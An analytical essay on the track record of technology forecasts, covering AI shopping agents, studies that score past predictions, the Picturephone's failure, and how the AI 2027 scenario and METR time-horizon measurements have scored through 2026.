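The best explanation for the delay up to about 2022 is that no software could yet carry out varied errands. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, warned two years after the European scenarios that most of the technologies they needed were not yet on the market. The other technologies arrived over the following decade. By 2012 hundreds of millions of people carried a phone with a microphone, a fast connection and access to online shops. Many of these phones had a spoken assistant, but none had an agent like Phil. Agents that could carry out varied errands appeared only after large language models did.

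The difficulty of language explains much less of what has happened since. By 2025, several companies were selling agents that could browse and buy. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted that personal assistants would struggle to gain wide use that year. If language had been the only obstacle, agents should be handling far more than 1 per cent of orders by now. Mistakes like those in Visa's test account for some of the shortfall, since few people want to return a television because their software chose the wrong one.

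### Standards and access

Eden blames the lack of open standards. Two groups of companies have now tried to supply such a standard for shopping. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, the payment company Stripe and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, developed one protocol, and Google developed another with Shopify, Walmart and Target. Each protocol lets a shop pass its checkout directly to an agent, so the agent doesn't have to navigate web pages designed for people.

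Forter's figures offer a test of how much these standards matter. Agents placed 85 per cent of their orders through a protocol in the week of 7 September 2026, but only 20 per cent in the week of 23 November. They placed the other 80 per cent by filling in the shops' ordinary pages. Forter also found that agents' orders had grown about 16-fold since the start of September. Together, these figures imply that protocol orders roughly quadrupled while orders through ordinary pages rose about 85-fold.

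That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents were mainly waiting for a standard. Most of the change came from one heavily advertised product, Muse, which uses the shops' ordinary pages and placed 53 per cent of all agents' orders in late November. But Muse shows that a capable agent can work without a special connection, which neither Eden nor the experts of 2001 expected.

It still needs permission, though. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The research firm EMARKETER reports that Shopify had also begun to resist them and Walmart had added rules to stop them from placing orders. Yet Shopify and Walmart both helped develop Google's protocol. In November 2026, Walmart also let its customers use Muse to look for Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black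 Friday* (2026). Retailers seem to object mainly to agents that operate on terms set by others.

### Whom the agent works for

In the European stories, the agent always acts in its owner's interest. Carmen's system alerts her that a Chardonnay she likes is on offer, and she adds it to her order. Eden says the real equivalent is a notification from the shop.

Retailers have good reasons to prefer the notification. According to the State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce*, a shop that admits an outside agent risks losing its direct relationship with the customer, but it may lose the sale if it refuses. Many have built their own assistants instead. Wahba cites an estimate that Amazon's assistant brought in $12 billion of extra sales in a year, and Walmart's claim that people who use its assistant spend 35 per cent more per order than the average customer. Those people may already have been planning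 larger purchases. Still, Walmart presents the higher spending as a success, and a shopper who wanted an agent to save money might disagree.

Independent agents have conflicts of interest too. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Muse sees its users' messages and purchases. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business. Shoppers in a survey described in MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026) were sceptical that agents act in their best interest.

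These conflicts explain little of the delay before 2022, because companies had no capable agents to keep out. They have had much more effect on which agents people can use now, and where.

### Security and liability

Existing fraud defences make it awkward to let an agent pay for things. Activant Capital says that payment systems check for signs of a human, such as typing patterns and mouse movements. An agent produces none of these, so an honest purchase can look almost identical to a theft. Activant has invested in companies that sell a solution, but its point is supported by Forter, which advises shops not to block agents along with other automated visitors.

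Companies have responded with ways to identify agents and limit what they can do. Visa has a protocol that lets an agent prove its identity with each request. BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026* reports that Visa's first live agent payments worked within predefined controls. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet, connected to Visa, Mastercard and American Express, that lets agents pay up to limits the customer sets. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, to check that Muse does only what the user has approved, according to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026).

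These controls reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't settle who pays when it buys the wrong thing within its limits. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a mistaken purchase by an agent that the cardholder chose to employ may not count as unauthorised. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists a Visa or Mastercard rule on liability for agents' purchases as a possibility for the coming year, along with a state law that would require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents.

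Unsettled liability is a good reason to be cautious about using agents for expensive purchases, but it can't be the main reason people avoid using them for cheap ones. Few shoppers would expect a legal dispute over an order of less than $50, and such orders made up 26 per cent of agents' orders on Forter's network.

### Did people want an agent?

Surveys seem to give contradictory answers, largely because they ask different questions:

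| What people said in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| They are open to AI buying on their behalf (Americans) | 69% |
| They have used AI for at least one shopping task | 54% |
| They trust AI to handle transactions for them | 23% |
| They trust agents to complete transactions without their approval | About 10% |

The first figure is from a marketing agency's survey in MediaPost's *Study* (2026), the middle two are from Wahba, and the last is from an Accenture survey described in Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026). Support falls as the questions get closer to letting money leave an account without a check. Accenture also found that 74 per cent trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but most of them did not extend that trust to unsupervised payments.

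Huxiu suggests a simpler reason for the gap between using AI to choose products and using it to buy them. Online shops had already made paying very easy, so an agent that takes over only the payment saves hardly any time. Someone buying a laptop might spend an evening reading about processors and screens but only a minute paying. The size of agents' orders fits this explanation, since they averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases, and were largest for travel, where there is a lot to compare. A mistake also costs more on an expensive purchase, so people can't be using agents only where the risk is low.

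Punie's study found a similar contrast much earlier. By 2003, companies had been promoting smart homes for more than a decade with little interest from consumers, while mobile phones had been one of the great successes of the 1990s. Punie argued that the way people adopt technology in their daily lives is more complicated than its promoters expect, and that loss of control was an obstacle to ambient intelligence. Using an agent means giving up some control, unlike using a phone, which the owner operates directly.

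Lack of demand can't explain why there were no capable agents in 2010, because people had no chance to reject them. It is still unclear whether people want them. Good agents have been available for about two years at most, and the average user in November 2026 had probably been using one for a few weeks.

### Is "not even close" still right?

Eden gave that verdict on Maria's agent in February 2026, seven months before Muse appeared. The verdict is now out of date for errands such as finding a product, filling in the forms and paying, because millions of people have an agent that can attempt all three.

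Eden is still right about the deal that Maria's agent struck with two companies' agents, and he is mostly right about trust. The stories showed people relying on their agents without hesitation, whereas the agents of 2026 have spending limits and ask for approval, and most people say they want to keep these controls.

The personal agent in the old scenarios therefore combined several predictions, which have turned out differently. Speech and basic knowledge of the user came late and are now ordinary. The ability to act across services arrived about fifteen years after 2010, clearly missing the predicted date, and it's too early to say how widely people will adopt it. The head of Accenture Song thinks agents could make 10 per cent of purchases next year. That would be 25 times their present share if Huxiu's figure is right and about 600 times if Manic's is.

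Of the predictions about personal agents, the one that they would negotiate with each other is the most likely to have been wrong rather than just late. The experts of 2001 assumed that companies would build software to bargain with their customers' software. So far, most shops have let agents use the same pages and pay the same prices as everyone else. A hotel that can fill its rooms this way has little reason to build an agent that gives discounts.

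## Which kinds of prediction held up, and why?

The European scenarios' predictions about networks came true long before their predictions about personal agents. Larger studies also found that accuracy varied widely by subject, with forecasts about computing, sensing and communication usually among the most accurate. Forecasts about aircraft, power stations and weapons were much less accurate, while some about business and population did well, so the differences can't be explained simply by hardware and infrastructure being more predictable than people.

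Three more studies help test that conclusion. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions by Americans of that period with what happened, and reports that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) reports how senior US Army scientists graded a 1992 study that had looked about 15 years ahead for most technologies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) uses later sales to check the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005.

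| Study | What counted as success | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Fulfilled or on the way | Technologies | Effects of technologies |
| Albright | Average mark from eight judges | Computers and communication, about 80% | Eight other fields, each 50% or less |
| Yokoo (Japanese surveys) | Fully realised, at any date | Information and communications | Energy, transport |
| Kott and Perconti | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | Information technologies, 0.87 | Physical technologies, 0.65 |
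| Mullins | Happened within 30% of the horizon | Demographics 41%, natural resources 40%, technology 37% | Energy 31%, environment 30%, economy 18% |
| Lyons and colleagues | Letter grades from army scientists | B for electronics, biotechnology, materials and atmospheric science | C for computing, optics and propulsion; D for manufacturing |
| Funk | Sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 4 of 40 technologies | The other 36 |

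Each row uses its own criterion, so results can be safely compared only within a row. In three of the rows, predictions about information technology held up better than the others. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why.

The army scientists are the exception, since they gave computing only a C. They were asked what the 1992 study had missed, and they marked it down for omissions including the World Wide Web, wireless communication and the spread of personal computers. A field could therefore get a low grade from them even with a high hit rate.

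In Mullins's row, the low figure for the economy is statistically clear, but the gap between demographics and technology could easily be due to chance. More than half of her economic forecasts came from scenario and gaming exercises, which may partly explain the low score.

### Information and physical technologies

The most detailed comparison is in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, where Kott and Perconti sorted their 81 statements about warfare in 2020 into seven groups. Statements about sensing averaged 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81. Weapons aimed at targets out of sight averaged 0.75, protection 0.67, vehicles and aircraft 0.66, and weapons aimed at visible targets 0.50. The 38 statements in the first three groups averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 in the other four.

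To test the difference, Kott and Perconti counted every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 as correct. By that standard, 36 of 38 statements about information technologies were correct, and 30 of 43 about physical ones. If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.0044). Counting only marks above 0.5 lowers the totals to 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the result is weaker but still statistically significant (p = 0.035).

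These probabilities are probably too low, because the test treats every statement as an independent trial, while several of the information statements describe much the same development. In those statements, commanders would see enemy vehicles on a screen, direct attacks by clicking on the vehicles, and stay connected while moving. Once armies had networked displays, all three predictions were likely to come true together.

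The physical group also contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts. O'Hanlon wrote that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while other forecasters predicted that aircraft would carry both. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so at least two of the four had to be wrong. Removing all four would raise the physical average to at most 0.72, still well below 0.87.

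Outside defence, the economist John Kay found a similar pattern when he reread Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts at the end of the century. Kahn and Wiener were right about fax machines, pocket telephones and banking systems that update accounts immediately, but wrong about personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and several new ways of generating electricity.

Some of the predictions Kay listed as failures have since come true, though about twenty years after Kahn and Wiener's deadline. Kay noted that cars still had petrol engines and that nobody had found an effective way to control appetite and weight. Millions of people now drive battery-powered cars, and drugs such as semaglutide substantially reduce appetite and weight.

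The army's experience with materials was similar. The scientists gave the 1992 study a B because its subjects were well chosen, but said progress had generally been slower than predicted. Titanium reinforced with silicon carbide fibres performed very well, and a plant opened to make it, but closed for lack of sales when the Cold War ended. Predictions about weapons did worse. In 2008 the electromagnetic gun was still about 20 years away, mainly because its power supply was too big for a combat vehicle.

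### Did falling costs make computing predictable?

Albright's explanation was that computing's steady gains and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

When a technology improves quickly and steadily, a forecaster can badly misjudge how much improvement a product needs and still come close to the date it arrives. Suppose a product becomes practical once computing is 1,000 times cheaper, and the cost of computing halves every two years. The product will arrive in about 20 years. A forecaster who thinks computing needs to be only 250 times cheaper will give a date just four years too early. If a technology improves by only 3 per cent a year, the same fourfold error shifts the date by 47 years.

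Extrapolation works only if the trend continues, and in 1967 other fields besides computing had impressive trends. Kay points out that people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could fly across in about six hours by 1969. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected much faster travel by 1999, but the flight still took about six hours.

Social trends can also stop suddenly. EUISS cites a 1983 article which calculated that, if change continued at its 1960 to 1980 pace, American wives aged 25 to 44 would within fifteen years be as likely as married men to have or seek a job, but this did not happen. The blogger Luu found that the futurist Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important just before it ended.

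A forecaster in 1967 could not tell from trends alone that computing would keep improving and aircraft would not. Albright, writing in 2002, already knew which trends had lasted, but a forecaster at the time would have needed a separate reason to expect more progress. One reason available then was that electronic components were still far larger than the laws of physics required, whereas airliners were already flying close to the speed of sound, above which drag and noise become much harder to manage.

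Even in computing, forecasters often misjudged how far the trend would go. According to Lyons and colleagues, the army's 1992 study correctly predicted processor speeds but underestimated how cheap memory would become. The scientists who assessed the study thought it was too optimistic about roughly a quarter of the topics they considered and too cautious about only a handful, several of which involved computing or optical electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also says that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic, but lists computers and wireless telephones as exceptions.

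Cost is still a more convincing explanation of Kott and Perconti's result than its rivals. Consumer reluctance can't explain why forecasts about sensors did better than those about guns, because armies buy both and the study required only a tested system for a forecast to count as correct. However, we can't tell from their data whether forecasts about electronics did better because electronics improved steadily or because guns, lasers and vehicles posed harder engineering problems.

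### Safety and regulation

Physical technologies can injure people, so they often need long testing and official approval. An aircraft maker can't deliver an unfinished wing and repair it later, as a software company can with a program.

The army review describes several technologies that ran into ethical, legal or safety problems. The 1992 study expected treatments that would strengthen soldiers' immune systems, but researchers had not solved the ethical and technical problems. Some other ways of improving soldiers' performance, such as blood doping and gene doping, were illegal. Certain lasers turned out to be dangerous to the eyes, and new materials made from very small particles raised questions about toxicity. Kahn and Wiener's proposal to dig with nuclear explosives also had an obvious safety problem.

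This explains some failures but probably not most. The army scientists blamed size, cost and power supply for many of the disappointments, and the Japanese panels gave technical difficulty as the most common reason for failure. Approval also tends to delay a technology rather than stop it, so its effect should be greatest in studies that judge predictions strictly by date.

### Technologies and their effects

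Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The comparison is useful because both kinds of prediction come from the same set, and that set predates electronic computers, so the success of computing forecasts can't explain the difference.

A prediction about a technology's effects usually depends on the technology arriving and on people responding to it as expected. Because either can fail to happen, such predictions would tend to do worse than predictions about the technology alone, even if forecasters understood people as well as they understood machines.

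Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Experts may have attempted harder questions, which would hide some of their advantage. Still, the finding is a reason not to trust a forecast about 2050 merely because specialists made it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

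### The Picturephone

The Picturephone shows that a forecast can be right about a device but badly wrong about how many people will use it. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, exhibited a video telephone in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in July 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. BizTech (2017) reports that by July 1974 Pittsburgh had only five subscribers left and the national total was in the hundreds.

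The device itself worked, showing a black-and-white picture on a screen about five inches square, with roughly half the detail of television. It would have passed Kott and Perconti's test as soon as AT&T put it on sale.

People disagree about why the Picturephone failed. BizTech blames the huge cost, and a historian quoted in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) describes early video calling as expensive and reserved for the elite or major public events. *The PicturePhone* (NYU Poly Archives) quotes Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, who wrote in 1992 that the failure "had little to do with either technology or cost". Noll thought that people did not want it. When he asked his lecture audiences, some wanted to see the person they were calling, but very few wanted to be seen.

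Later events count against Noll. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) says that video calling became mainstream when it arrived on smartphones, from about 2010, and that millions of people now use it every day. Many people were evidently willing to be seen on calls once video cost them almost nothing extra.

AT&T's revenue hopes for the Picturephone suggest how much price mattered. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes the company's expectation that a million sets might bring in a billion dollars. If that meant annual revenue, each set would have cost its user $1,000 a year, about a tenth of the median American family's income in 1970.

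Noll is more persuasive about how AT&T went wrong. The company's research had found that businesses mostly wanted to send documents and drawings, which fax machines later let them do. He argued that once senior managers commit to a product, the company's own market researchers report only the good news. AT&T spent about $500 million on the Picturephone, so its demand forecasts also served to justify that spending.

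### How many people have to act?

Besides price, another obstacle was that both people on a call needed a Picturephone. If one telephone user in a hundred had owned one, and people had called each other at random, only one call in 10,000 could have included pictures. The real share would have been higher because offices would have bought sets to call particular branches or customers, but the first buyers still had hardly anyone to call on them.

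Predictions seem to become riskier as more separate parties have to act before anyone benefits. The number of parties alone does not explain much. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted immediate electronic banking, which involved thousands of banks and shops, but a bank that computerised its accounts could save money even if other banks did nothing. Mobile phones also spread through millions of separate decisions, and the first owner could already call every ordinary telephone.

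It is therefore more useful to ask whether the first person or company to adopt a technology gains from it before others join. A personal agent that fills in existing web pages can help its first user right away, but one that has to bargain with a hotel's agent can't do so until the hotel has one too. This test cannot explain failures such as the electromagnetic gun, which needed only one army to want it and engineers who could make it small enough.

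### Existence and wide use

Predictions about devices may seem to have held up better than predictions about behaviour partly because of how they are scored. A device often counts as a success once somebody sells it, but a change in behaviour counts only when many people take part. The European scenarios of 2010 were scored this way.

Funk's data make it possible to estimate how much the choice of criterion matters, because he gives approximate sales for most of the technologies on *Technology Review*'s lists:

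| Criterion applied to the same 40 technologies | Successes |
|---|---|
| Sales above $10 billion | 4 (10%) |
| Sales above $1 billion | 12 (30%) |
| Sales above $100 million | 19 (48%) |

The four that passed Funk's test were data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. (His table shows four successes out of 40, or 10 per cent, although one passage in his article gives the rate as 2.5 per cent.) Everything with sales above $100 million must have been on sale, so at least 48 per cent would have passed Kott and Perconti's test. Using their test instead of Funk's would therefore raise the success rate by at least 38 percentage points, which is more than the gap between information and physical technologies in the army study.

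Funk's test is defensible because the magazine had promised technologies that would soon have "a profound impact on the economy". But sales are a poor measure of some kinds of impact, and he couldn't find sales figures for seven of the 40 entries because they were too vague. The result also depends on when sales are measured. Natural language processing, from the 2001 list, had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in his data, but it has since produced large language models and would easily pass his test today. Funk replies to this kind of objection that a forecast is of little use to people making decisions if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true.

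Wise's gap in accuracy between forecasts of technologies and forecasts of their effects may have a similar cause, since most effects appear only after many people start using a technology. To test how much of the gap is real, someone scoring the forecasts could check both whether each technology existed by the forecast date and whether most of its intended users had adopted it. If forecasts of wide use were equally inaccurate for machines and habits, most of the supposed difference between predicting technology and predicting people would disappear.

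### Predictions about society that succeeded

Some predictions of wide use came true. Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, a prediction as much about companies as about machines. The European experts of 2001 were right that advertising would pay for free services. Mullins's forecasts about population did slightly better than her technology forecasts.

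The novelist H. G. Wells may have done even better. According to a review summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80 per cent of the predictions in his 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. In his books, he foresaw motorways and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington. The 80 per cent figure needs some caution, because "at least partly" is a generous standard and reviewers are more likely to reread a prophet already famous for being right.

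Most of these successful predictions extended trends that had already begun. Large companies were using computers in 1967, advertising had paid for radio and television for decades, and cities had been spreading along railway lines well before 1901. Firms could also profit without waiting for the rest of society to change. The less successful social predictions in the European stories, such as commuters accepting lifts from strangers, required people to change their habits for a benefit that depended on many others doing the same.

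### What the forecasters left out

Funk looked for omissions by searching the business press for technologies that had barely started to grow by 2003, had sales above $10 billion in 2015, and had never appeared on *Technology Review*'s lists. He found eight:

| Technology missed | Sales in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Smartphones | $400 billion |
| Cloud computing | $175 billion |
| Internet of Things (connected everyday objects) | $130 billion |
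| Tablet computers | $60 billion |
| Social networking | $23.6 billion |
| Financial technology | $20 billion |
| Electronic books | $14.5 billion (US only) |
| Wearable computing | $13.8 billion |

With the four successes, this makes 12 technologies above $10 billion, and the magazine had named a third of them. The true share could be lower, because Funk did not try to find every technology the magazine missed.

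The score could also be higher, because some of the eight misses are debatable. The magazine had listed wireless sensor networks, which are a large part of the Internet of Things, and grid computing, which, like cloud computing, lets people use distant machines. Funk dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007, though earlier models were already popular by 2005. Even on a generous count, the lists missed social networking and the tablet.

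Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university scientists. Many of its choices, such as glycomics (the study of sugars in living things) and T-rays, sound like research fields, whereas the technologies it missed are products and services that combine existing parts. He recommends watching fast-improving components and asking what new products they will make affordable.

The advice is sensible, but his evidence is incomplete. He shows that the successful technologies depended on better electronics or a faster internet, but so did some that failed his test, including wireless sensor networks and flexible transistors. His examples from 2017 provide a small test of the advice. He contrasted driverless vehicles and virtual reality, which he attributed to improving components, with science-based ideas such as the hyperloop, a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube. Driverless taxis now carry paying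 passengers in several cities, and the best-known hyperloop company has closed. However, few people use virtual reality every day.

All eight of Funk's omissions depend on computing or the internet, the fields where forecasts usually score best. Kahn and Wiener expected powerful, widely used computers, but Kay notes that they imagined terminals connected to a giant central machine and missed the personal computer. The army's 1992 study predicted battlefield networks but not the web. Falling costs made it fairly safe to predict that computing would spread, but they also made so many new products possible that forecasters missed some of the largest.

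## How have detailed AI scenarios scored so far?

Some AI forecasts make predictions for dates so near that people began scoring them within a year. The most detailed is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

Shell's planners and the European experts of 2001 denied that they were making predictions, but Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They later added that 2027 was only the single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought events would probably move more slowly than in their scenario. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that programs better than the best humans, which arrives in March 2027 in the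 scenario.

### Measuring pace instead of counting hits

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the simplest multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Lifland has given the project's figure as 0.44, so its spreadsheet evidently compares different points on the curve.

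Another method is to compare actual progress by a fixed date with the progress in the scenario. The scenario had AI systems improving from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, so the actual gain was (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72), or 0.19, of the gain in the scenario. This method gives the same answer as comparing times only if progress is steady.

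A multiplier can also adjust the dates for the rest of the scenario. In the scenario, progress from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

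The method gives partial credit that is easy to interpret, but it assumes that the scenario predicts the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their pace. Allowing more time does not correct a prediction of an event that never happens.

### What the authors found

The overall result was 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. The 15 numerical predictions have a plain average of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100 per cent, the other eight must have averaged about 53 per cent. The AI Futures Project's main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so it sensibly preferred to average by category, even though this lowered its own score.

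OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Valuation was well behind the scenario at the time, but by spring 2026 Lifland considered it about on trend, based on private-market prices that put the leading companies near the scenario's $1 trillion.

One of the lowest scores, 17 per cent of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. This mostly reflects an overestimate of the starting point, because the authors had since decided that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they thought when they wrote the scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had put it at 1.2 times normal speed and predicted 1.4 by the end of the year, but later concluded that it rose from 1.05 to 1.23. Measured from the original starting point, progress was 0.03 ÷ 0.2, or 15 per cent of the predicted pace. Measured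 from the corrected one, it was 0.18 ÷ 0.2, or 90 per cent.

A review by the team behind AI 2027 rated most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace. AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025. This is unusual, since technology forecasters have more often overestimated how quickly people would adopt a product. AI 2027 overestimated the leading company's advantage, which it put at three to nine months. The review estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

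The forecasters marked some of their own predictions leniently. They had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through the office messaging services Slack and Teams. They saw little sign of heavy use there but gave themselves credit for the "spirit" of the prediction. They also admitted that one passage, about written rules for a model's behaviour, described something already true at publication.

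### Two curves for the same time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The same system's 50 per cent horizon is longer, because it requires success only half the time.

For the 80 per cent horizon on programming tasks, the AI Futures Project reported two multipliers, 1.04 and 0.66. The first compares reality with a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model that matches the scenario's speed. The second compares reality with the curve on a published graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is the right one for testing the model, while 0.66 is the right one for judging the published forecast, because it uses the curve people saw.

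Time horizons measure AI progress unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate even when the speed at which the systems are improving changes.

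METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The forecasters' view of the scenario changed several times during 2026. Their February grading noted that their expected dates had moved later during 2025. By April, programming agents had improved faster than the forecasters had expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

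In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the change from February may come from scoring a different set of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, which would tend to raise the score. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, many of which were on pace, which would tend to lower it. A fair comparison would require scoring the same predictions on both dates.

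The August grading also listed failed predictions that a pace multiplier describes poorly. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. It also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of the security level that OpenBrain reaches in the story. The project's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, since one index put the gap at around seven months.

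In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

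In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone and calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Treating the acceleration as multiplicative gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The bottom of METR's range gives only 1.2 (1.3^0.8), which could eliminate the lead.

Three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

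After the METR report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In February, their adjusted projection had put even the start of the leap in mid-2028. The pace of progress in one year, relative to the scenario, was a poor guide to the next year's pace because the scenario describes progress that speeds itself up.

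### METR's measurements during 2026

METR's time horizons can be used to test forecasters against a simple baseline, the long-run trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. Extending the trend would have given somewhat less than 20. By March she had decided that her forecast was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five, though the plausible range for its score was 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

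That range is so wide that it is hard to tell how far off her January forecast was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could also shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent however the reanalysis calculated it. A forecast of how fast horizons will double is therefore much easier to score than a forecast that they will reach a particular number of hours.

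The March figure also provides a rough check on the scenario. To keep up with it, AI would need an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, according to the February grading. The new model's 12 hours was a 50 per cent horizon, so its 80 per cent horizon must have been shorter. Even starting from 12 hours, reaching 120 would take about 13 months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo estimated in April. Public models would miss the target on that trend, but the scenario is about models inside a company, which may be ahead of public ones.

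METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the scenario because research depends on choosing good questions as well as writing programs.

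### Marks from outside

An independent tracker covers 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In 2026 its maintainer listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

The maintainer combined the first three groups to get 27 out of 53, or 51 per cent. Leaving out the predictions that nobody could test yet raises the score to 61 per cent, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87 per cent. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26 per cent. Depending on the scoring method, the scenario could be described as mostly right or mostly unproven.

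Hacking skill seems to have come earlier than in the story, while general programming scores came later. A Claude model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a comparable system does in the story. The maintainer used this as the chief example of the main finding, which was that risks were arriving before the capabilities meant to produce them. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so the example doesn't fit that description well.

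*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, covers similar topics and was published a year earlier, in June 2024. A scorecard published two years later assessed eight of its predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

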